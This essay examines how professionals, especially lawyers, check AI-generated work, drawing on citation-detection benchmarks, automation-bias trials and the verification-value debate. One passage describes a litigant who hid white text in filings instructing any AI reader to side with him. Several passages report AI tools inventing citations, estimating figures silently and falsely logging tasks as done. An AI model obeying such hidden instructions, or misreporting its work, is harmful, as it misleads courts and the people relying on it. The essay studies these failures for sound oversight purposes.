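Checking citations by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do it. They took 1,000 short excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had written for an earlier study about what a case had decided, and checked each one by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Only 42 were right. The whole set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error.

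Liu and colleagues then ran five language models on 390 of these texts. Each model could look up citations in CourtListener, read the judgments and search the web, taking up to 30 steps per text. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table shows how they created each kind of error and what share the two strongest systems caught.

| Error | How Liu and colleagues made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
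| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No such case | Made up a series of law reports, with random volume and page numbers | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation don't match | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number to an earlier page of the same judgment | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
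| Misstated holding | Altered what the brief said the case decided, or used a false statement from the earlier study | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, detected the most errors overall, 84.4%. Without the search tools it caught only 58.2%, so a large part of its success came from comparing the brief with actual judgments.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Calculated roughly from the published figures, that is about one false alarm per text, or around nine for every 30 citations, and the lawyer would have to check them all. Claude Code was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged, but it caught only 62.8% of the errors. A firm choosing between them would have to decide whether it would rather check more false alarms or miss more errors.

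Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. The better systems looked elsewhere before deciding, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case. A human checker should do the same, because failing to find a case in one database is weak evidence that the case is fake.

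Gaps in the data also help explain the poor results on page numbers. About a fifth of the judgments that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often come from commercial publishers, and a better model would not fix that. Some other misses look easier to fix. In 37% of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 ran out of steps before it reached the faulty citation.

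The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates how well GPT-5 detects them. One of the planted citations was to "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from a series of law reports that doesn't exist. Real fabrications can be more plausible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, ChatGPT invented a decision and placed it at 925 F.3d 1339, in a series that American lawyers routinely use. On the other hand, a misquotation that replaces one word with a synonym is probably harder to spot than many of the quotations that AI tools make up. Liu and colleagues warn that the results may not fully apply to real filings.

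Such a system could still be useful for a first pass. It found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a quotation with "theoretical and broad" where the court had written "abstract and sweeping". But the test did not cover overruled cases, unsound reasoning, false certificates or missing authorities, so the lawyer would still have to check for those even if the system found nothing wrong with her brief.

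### Whether anything is missing

Williams argues that reviewing an output cannot reveal an omission "even in principle", because nothing in the output shows what is missing. In his view, the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do. If he is right, lawyers who are required to review AI drafts for completeness cannot establish it by review alone.

The output can sometimes reveal an omission, so his claim that nothing in it does is too strong. If a brief states a legal test with four parts and argues only three, an attentive reader can see the gap. A specialist may also notice at once that the leading case in her field is missing. She is using her memory as a reference source, though it covers only the cases she knows.

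Other omissions leave a slight sign in the text. Williams reports that a New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. For example, the filings ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court. A reader who sees that every authority in a brief comes from some other court may become suspicious, but she still has to search for the missing decision. If the brief covers every part of the legal test, cites the right court and reads well, a reader who doesn't already know the missing case has no reason to suspect an omission.

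His claim that the only remedy is to redo the work is less convincing, because auditors have a standard way of looking for omissions without redoing a company's bookkeeping. To test whether a recorded sale took place, an auditor starts from the entry in the accounts and looks for the delivery note. To test whether any sales are missing, she starts from the delivery notes and looks for the entries, since a sale that nobody entered can't be found by starting from the accounts.

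Checking the 30 authorities one by one tests only what is already in the brief, just as starting from the accounts tests only what was recorded. To look for missing cases, the lawyer has to start outside the brief. She could search a database for the legal question, limit the search to courts whose decisions bind the judge, and compare the results with the brief. She could also run the main authorities through a citator or look at what the other side has cited. Each of these repeats part of the research but none of the drafting, so it should take less work than starting again. Searching with the same AI tool would be a poor substitute, because it might miss the same case for the same reason.

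These searches can't show that a brief cites every case it should, because there is no complete list of those cases. An auditor does have a complete list if a company numbers its delivery notes in sequence, so she can tell when she has reached the end. Williams makes a similar contrast with software that sorts documents in litigation. Lawyers can measure what share of the relevant documents the software found because the set of documents is fixed, but nobody can calculate the equivalent share for a brief.

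The lawyer can still get a rough indication of how much the tool missed. Suppose her own search finds ten cases that belong in the brief, and the brief includes only eight of them. The tool has probably also missed some relevant cases that her search didn't find. Its true miss rate is likely to be higher than two in ten, because famous cases are easy to find and both searches will have found them. If the brief includes all ten, that is encouraging but doesn't prove that it is complete.

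A checklist of expected content takes even less work. For a brief, it might list a binding authority for each main proposition, every part of the legal test, the strongest case against the client, and the facts that help and hurt the client. Checklists work best for documents that always have the same structure. A checklist will remind the lawyer to look for an adverse case but won't tell her which one, and it can't cover a point its author didn't think of. The author should write it from the rules and the file, because a list based on the AI's draft may have the same gaps as the draft.

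Williams's argument is therefore sound as a warning against relying on review, but the lawyer still has options between redoing everything and doing nothing. His own list includes verifying what she can and accepting some risk on the rest. She can find some omissions with moderate effort, though that won't let her certify that there are none.

Professional rules don't always require a reviewer to search for what an AI tool left out. Under the SRA's code of conduct, solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases "of which you are aware". If a solicitor never searches and so is unaware of a case that her AI tool left out, she would not breach that rule, though she might breach her separate duty to provide a competent service.

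### Whether the signs of authenticity are real

Readers rely on signatures, certificates and official formats so that they don't have to check all the content themselves. *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, which the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal decided on 12 August 2026, shows what happens when an AI tool reproduces them. Mach (2026) describes the case in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*. A father who represented himself was appealing an order on parenting time and child support. The court's rules required a trial transcript from a certified court reporter, and he filed a certificate saying he had ordered one from a transcription company.

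Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the child's mother, found that the transcript the father filed was incomplete. The court gave him another chance, and he filed a second version. Connors compared it with a transcript she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. She then contacted the transcriber named on both of his versions, who said she had neither prepared nor certified them. The father eventually admitted that he had used several AI tools. He said the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge.

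Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal. She wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool" and described the father's conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, quotes a passage in which she added that without diligent counsel, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record.

Rereading the second transcript would probably not have exposed most of the discrepancies. A transcript is wrong when it differs from what people said in the courtroom, but someone who has only the transcript can't make that comparison, and a wrong sentence can be as fluent and plausible as the right one. Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, makes the point in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*: "Nobody spotted it by staring harder at the same document."

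Connors made two separate comparisons, and both were necessary. The independent transcript showed that the text was wrong, but a genuine transcriber can also make mistakes. Connors established that the certificate was false by calling the transcriber, which would not have shown whether the text was accurate.

Rereading catches errors that clash with what the reader already knows. An Indiana appeal judge, Paul Felix, noticed that a trial transcript attributed an objection to the bailiff and the prosecution's closing argument to the court, according to the opinion quoted on Language Log, a linguistics blog. Anyone who knows how a trial works can see that this is wrong. Felix suspected AI had helped prepare the transcript, and 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that he warned that proofreading was part of a court reporter's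 job. Proofreading would have been enough to catch those errors, but not to catch a witness's "I did see him" transcribed as "I didn't see him".

AI output can also mislead a reviewer about who wrote it. In *R v Gibson*, an English criminal appeal from September 2026, a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, aimed at securing the highest sentence. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, note that the statement drew on what the victim had said. A reviewer who compared it with the interview might therefore have confirmed many of the facts, but would not have learned that the words and emphasis came from Copilot, following the officer's instructions. To find that out, the reviewer would have had to ask how the statement was written.

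A document can also contain material that a human reader doesn't see. Hopkins describes a Connecticut case in which a litigant hid tiny white text on the white background of his filings, most of it instructions for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the matter, so the hidden text had no effect. But a lawyer who has an AI tool summarise her opponent's filing, and then checks the summary against the printed page, could find a conclusion that nothing on the page explains.

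Hopkins accepts that nobody can rebuild every document from scratch, and a lawyer can't telephone everyone who has signed something. The lawyer can give priority to signs of reliability that people are accepting instead of checking. If nobody intends to compare the transcript with the recording because the transcript has a certificate, it is worth calling the person who signed the certificate. LIANS also concludes that lawyers should confirm the accuracy of their opponents' documents as well as their own.

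### The same errors in a clinical note, an audit and a code change

The seven questions also work outside law, with different reference sources. The table gives invented examples for a note that an AI tool drafts from a recording of a doctor's consultation, an audit working paper (the auditor's record of a test and its result), and a change to a computer program.

| Question | Clinical note | Audit working paper | Code change |
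| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the source exist? | Records an abdominal examination that never happened | Cites an invoice that the client doesn't have | Calls a library function that doesn't exist |
| Is it reported correctly? | Gives a dose of 50 mg when the patient said 15 mg | Records an £18,000 invoice as £81,000 | Sets a time limit of 30 seconds when the specification says 300 |
| Does it support the claim? | Treats a normal chest X-ray as ruling out a clot in the lung | Uses a purchase order as proof that goods arrived | Offers as proof of a fix a test that never runs the changed code |
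| Is it still current? | Lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last month | Applies an accounting standard that has since been replaced | Uses a version of a library with a known security flaw |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Raises the dose of a drug to treat a symptom that the drug is causing | Concludes from one branch's invoices that every branch's sales are right | Assumes that two users will never save the same record at once |
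| Are the signs of authenticity real? | Carries a "reviewed by" line copied from an older note | Relies on a bank's confirmation letter that the bank never sent | States that all tests passed when nobody ran them |
| Is anything missing? | Leaves out the penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned | Leaves out a loan that the company took out in December | Has no check that the user is allowed to see the record |

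For the clinical note, the recording would show whether the doctor examined the abdomen, what dose the patient reported, and whether the patient mentioned an allergy. It would not show that the patient had stopped taking a drug if nobody mentioned it. A note that matches the recording can therefore still be wrong about the patient, and for some items the doctor has to ask the patient or look at the pharmacy's records.

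The auditor who doubts the bank's letter is in much the same position as Connors with the transcript. She has to contact the bank, and she should get the contact details from another source, since whoever forged the letter could also have supplied the telephone number. To look for the missing loan, she can take the bank's own list of the company's borrowings and check that each one appears in the accounts.

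A programmer has an advantage over both of them because she can run the output. A call to a function that doesn't exist will usually fail when the program is built or when it reaches that line. The missing permission check causes no such failure. The program shows the record even to people who shouldn't see it, and a test will expose the problem only if it requests the record as one of those people. If the AI tool also wrote the tests, it may have overlooked the same case in them, and they could all pass despite the error. The reviewer can avoid this by writing a few tests from the specification before she looks at the tool's.

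## How often professionals catch AI errors

Reviewers can still miss errors when they know what kinds to look for. Williams considers the rate at which people catch incorrect output the most critical rate in legal review. Experiments in several professions have measured this rate, or something close to it, and reviewers often did poorly.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of errors in an output that a reviewer catches. If three of the 30 authorities in the brief are faulty and the lawyer finds two of them, her detection rate is 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. If the lawyer also rejects three of the 27 sound authorities, her false alarm rate is 11%.

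The share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate mean little without each other. A lawyer could catch every error by striking out all 30 authorities, but she would also lose the valid ones. If she accepted all 30, she would raise no false alarms but miss every error.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first unaided and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some errors were planted. The analysis used 26 planted errors, all of which an expert could have spotted from the video.

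The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They were over four times as likely to object to a bad score as to a sound one, but they still missed more than half of the bad ones.

### How much error is left after review

The residual error rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer misses. If 4% of authorities are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones, the residual error rate is 20% of 4%, or 0.8%. Halving the tool's error rate therefore lowers the residual rate as much as halving the share of errors that the reviewer misses.

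Even a residual error rate of 0.8% matters, because a brief has many authorities and one bad citation can be enough for a sanction. If each of the 30 authorities has an independent 4% chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.96^30, or 71%. The table shows how that chance falls as the lawyer catches more faults.

| Detection rate | Chance that each authority is still faulty | Chance of at least one fault in the brief |
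| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4% | 71% |
| 50% | 2% | 45% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 21% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 99.2% | 0.03% | 1% |

The last row is calculated backwards from a 99% chance that the whole brief has no faults. This requires each authority to have no more than about a one in 3,000 chance of still being faulty after the lawyer's check. That is 0.84% of the original 4% chance, so the lawyer can miss at most 0.84% of the faults. At the 44% detection rate from the teaching videos, the brief would have a 49% chance of still containing at least one fault.

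The 4% is an assumption, although it lies between the lowest and highest rates of bad citations that Liu and colleagues found in the later ChatGPT models. The assumption of independence is probably false. A tool that gets a legal test wrong may misuse four authorities for the same reason, and a tired lawyer may miss all four. If faults cluster, fewer briefs contain a fault, but those that do contain more of them. The calculation also leaves out cases that the brief should have cited but didn't.

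### Experiments with doctors and teachers

In the best-known experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment in detail.

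When the AI's suggestion was correct, readers at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%. These figures are minimum detection rates, because a reader might have rejected the wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating.

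The study shows what people do with advice they think comes from an AI, but not how they would work with a real product over months. After the first ten, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool with that error rate.

More recent trials have used real language models and found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

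After statistical adjustment, the physicians with flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The advice was optional, and only about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A 20-hour course evidently didn't make these doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

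In a much larger experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some teachers that an AI had produced the score and others that a human colleague had. PsyPost reports that over 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. When the score was too harsh, the revised marks from teachers told it came from an AI were 22% further from the correct mark than those from teachers told it came from a colleague. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The work and the score were identical for both groups, so at least some of the problem comes from who people think made the error.

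Megalokonomou told PsyPost that the study tested the usual reassurance about AI, "don't worry, a human will check its work".

There is less evidence about lawyers. Scientific American reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, and that courts now add around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Some of the filings came from people without lawyers. These cases show that bad citations get past the people who file them, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many errors lawyers caught before filing and how many neither lawyers nor courts noticed.

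### Checking the work of an AI agent

An agent's answer can be harder to check than a score because it may depend on dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant believed a log that listed three items in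 a shopping cart when the cart held two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text that explained the answer with links to screenshots, or a specification that listed the agent's assumptions and what had to be true for the answer to be correct. They could also always open the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers doubted | Average time per answer |
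| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why participants did worst with the flowchart, which made the process easy to follow but let them skip the details. The comparison is only suggestive, because each type of summary was used with different tasks and participants spent the most time on the specification.

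The third study was better controlled. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into a new interface with links to each step, and compared it with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the log and the same number with the new interface, so the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms.

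People found the errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The interface showed green ticks beside requirements that the agent's log recorded as met, even where the log was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A law firm that asked its lawyers how sure they were after using such a tool would get a misleading answer.

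Programmers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are understandable when there is a lot of code to review, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the faulty case.

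### Experience, time and rare errors

Experience usually helps, but how much varies widely. In the mammogram study, it roughly doubled the share of correct ratings when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced readers were still wrong more than half the time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI findings as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the AI may have had some effect on very experienced readers too, but the difference between the groups is large.

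*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes chest X-ray research in which even experts followed incorrect advice. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. A partner with 20 years in employment law may therefore be a good reviewer of an employment brief but a mediocre reviewer of a tax brief, even though her seniority is the same for both.

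Coming across AI errors may also make people check more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI citations against law reports. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The causation could run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications. The ratings also reflect how often students say they check, which isn't the same as how often they catch errors.

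How often professionals catch errors depends on the kind of error as well as the reviewer. The experts in the teaching-video study caught large errors more often than small ones. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries of real cases harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had used the AI tools of two major legal databases and complained that they "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" claimed. A single detection rate for a whole brief would hide this difference, because a lawyer might catch nearly every invented case but half of the misstated ones.

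Time pressure probably lowers detection, but the evidence is thin. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or the AI's likely weaknesses, and some on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The study used workshops meant to improve interfaces, and it didn't measure how many errors the experts missed.

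According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 law students in a University of Minnesota trial had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini, and in many cases the memo got slightly worse. The professors who ran the trial advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when tired. But because every student had the same 20 minutes, the trial can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the tool.

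One test varied the amount of checking, but its reviewers were AI models. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model looked for a single wrong figure in a draft. It caught none of the errors when it could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may perform differently, but neither a person nor a model can tell that a figure is wrong without opening its source, unless the figure looks implausible.

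The rarity of errors may be the most important factor in professional work, but the experiments reveal least about it because they plant errors in a quarter to a half of the items so that there are enough to count. A lawyer whose tool gets 4% of authorities wrong would see one faulty authority in every 25, on average. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the concern in radiology that a reader's threshold for calling something suspicious may shift without her noticing when a list contains an unusually high share of cancers. The same could happen to a reviewer used to clean output. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate.

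If people do check less carefully as errors become rarer, the residual error rate won't fall in proportion to the tool's error rate. Suppose a new version cuts the tool's error rate from 4% to 2%, but the lawyer's detection rate drops from 80% to 60% because she has come to trust it. The residual error rate is 0.8% both before and after the update.

### Explanations, warnings and judging the case first

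*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that adding explanations to AI output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. When an answer is wrong, its explanation usually gives the reviewer reasons to accept it. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently, so explanations might help more if they directed reviewers to the evidence.

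The kind of explanation an AI gives seems to matter a great deal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose the legal provision that the content broke. One version gave conventional explanations, while the other used evaluative AI, which sets out evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative version chose the correct provision more often, by 28 percentage points. An equivalent tool for legal briefs would show the passages in a judgment that support the lawyer's sentence alongside those that count against it.

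General warnings seem to do little to help professionals catch AI errors. In the chest X-ray research, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The experts in the teaching-video study knew the AI could be wrong but still missed more than half of the planted errors.

A warning about a particular case may work better than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light, which combined the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6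 points higher than the other, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the group saw both the general figure and the case-specific ratings, the trial can't show which of them helped.

A red light shows a doctor where to look, but a green light on a wrong recommendation might make her check less carefully than she would with no light. An automated citation checker poses the same risk for a lawyer.

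Many people recommend forming a judgment before looking at the AI's answer, to avoid anchoring on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. A doctor who writes down her diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's and look again if they disagree.

The direct evidence is mixed. The 12 experts in the teaching-video study all scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, but caught only 44% of the planted errors. They might have caught fewer if they had seen the AI's scores first, but the study had no group that did. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a first reading after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and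 sometimes they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output also suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist can read a scan before she opens the AI's report, but a lawyer who wrote her own brief first would have no need for the AI's draft. She could still take a few minutes to write down the two or three cases she expects to see in it.

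### Why professionals sometimes do better with AI

Several studies appear to contradict this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for American courts that review default judgments, in which a plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. The tool checks the case file against a list of legal requirements and makes recommendations that cite the documents. For requirements that involve a lot of searching, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

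*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. General cardiologists produced better assessments and made fewer errors with AMIE than without it. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses, and the paper concludes that cardiologists catch most of them. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy in reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%.

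In the knee study, almost half of the mistakes that remained were due to automation bias. Clinicians can be much more accurate with a tool and still be bad at catching its errors. For example, a doctor who is right 85% of the time alone might use a tool that is right 90% of the time. If she keeps all its good advice and corrects 40% of the bad, she will be right 94% of the time, even though she misses most of the tool's errors. If the tool's advice is wrong half the time, as in the trials with planted errors, her accuracy falls to 70% with the same 40% detection rate.

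Studies of overall performance help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool. But a professional who has to answer for each error needs studies of planted errors, which measure how often people catch them, since a court won't excuse a citation to an invented case just because the firm's briefs have improved on average.

Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where a person and an AI together get better results than either could alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Synergy is far from guaranteed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives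 on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently rejected or ignored a good deal of correct advice, so under-reliance was harmful too.

The settings also differ in how easily the reviewer can check the evidence. The court tool cites the document behind each recommendation, which the reviewer can open. A mammogram reader has only the image and her own skill to check the AI's rating, and a wrong rating has already influenced how she sees the image.

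The errors differ too. Researchers plant errors that matter and are plausible enough to be worth testing, while the cardiologists often described AMIE's hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice. Researchers plant errors because they can calculate a detection rate only if they know where all the errors are.

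The reference standard can also make the AI look better than it is. In the teaching-video study, the average gap between the experts' scores and the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after the experts saw the AI's scores. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, so part of that improvement may be agreement with the AI rather than greater accuracy.

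Professionals may copy AI output less in real clinics than in laboratory studies. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had first talked to an AI chatbot with their notes on patients who hadn't, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This suggests that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. The comparison can't show whether they caught its mistakes, because a single wrong detail wouldn't change the general character of a note.

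When the lawyer checks a quotation in her brief, she is like the court reviewer, who can open a document and find a clear answer. A very high detection rate is plausible for quotations if she opens every judgment. Deciding whether the argument holds together is closer to the radiologist's task, because she has only her own knowledge to test a fluent suggestion against. None of these experiments gives her grounds to expect a 99.2% detection rate from reading alone.

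## What checking costs and who pays

A lawyer who opens all 30 judgments cited in an AI-drafted brief should catch far more bad citations than one who only reads the draft, but it will take her hours. If checking takes more time than the AI tool saved, she would have done better to write the brief herself.

### Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, thinks that checking will often use up whatever time AI saves a lawyer. His argument in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) has four main premises:

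1. The net value of an AI tool is what it saves minus what it costs to verify its output.
2. AI tools have no built-in connection to the facts, and nobody can see how they reach an answer, so a lawyer can't take their output on trust.
3. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court, so they must verify whatever they use.
4. The more important the work, the more a mistake costs, and the more verification the work needs.

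Yuvaraj concludes that the more efficiency lawyers gain from AI, the more they will need to verify, so the net gain will often be negligible.

The paper subtracts the cost of verification from the savings and defines both broadly, according to passages quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. Savings include time, salaries and other resources. Verification covers completeness and relevance as well as accuracy, so it includes looking for missing cases. Yuvaraj doesn't expect automated checking to reduce the cost, because the checking software may have the same flaws as the tool it checks.

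In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. He calls his conclusion a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

The first premise subtracts the cost of verification but not the cost of errors that remain after checking. By this formula, a lawyer who checks nothing gets the most value from the tool, because she has no verification cost. Yuvaraj avoids that result by requiring exhaustive verification. But even careful reviewers miss errors, so the formula should also subtract the expected cost of missed errors.

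It also leaves out any improvement in the work. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Promise for Clients Isn't Lower Bills, It's Better Outcomes* (2026) argues that the legal profession is wrong to focus on hours saved, and that clients should ask whether AI makes the work better. If the tool finds a helpful case the lawyer would have missed, her client may be better off even if she saves no time.

The fourth premise needs more support than Yuvaraj gives it. Opening a judgment takes as long in a parking dispute as in a murder appeal. A sensible lawyer makes more checks in the murder appeal, but she would also do so if a junior had written the brief. Higher stakes call for more checking with or without AI, so only the extra checking that AI requires counts against the tool. The premises don't show that this extra checking grows as fast as the savings.

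### What the critics get right

The Canadian legal blog Slaw published a detailed critique, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, soon after the paper appeared. It makes several objections:

- Yuvaraj offers no new data, and no study that times lawyers at work.
- Tasks vary, and a firm can use AI for some parts of a file without using it for legal research.
- Lawyers already verify everything, including juniors' memos and experts' reports.
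- General-purpose chatbots are the wrong tools for legal research, so their failures prove little about better ones.
- People make mistakes too.
- The technology is improving quickly.

The complaint about data is fair, and it matters because Yuvaraj's conclusion is about quantities. But the critique gives no timings either. It asserts that editing a decent first draft is faster than writing one, even with verification, which is the point in dispute.

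The most damaging objection is that the effort of checking varies by task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) reads Yuvaraj's paradox as a claim that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. On that reading, the paradox gives lawyers a reason to work out for each task whether AI saves more effort than checking takes, but not to expect the same answer every time.

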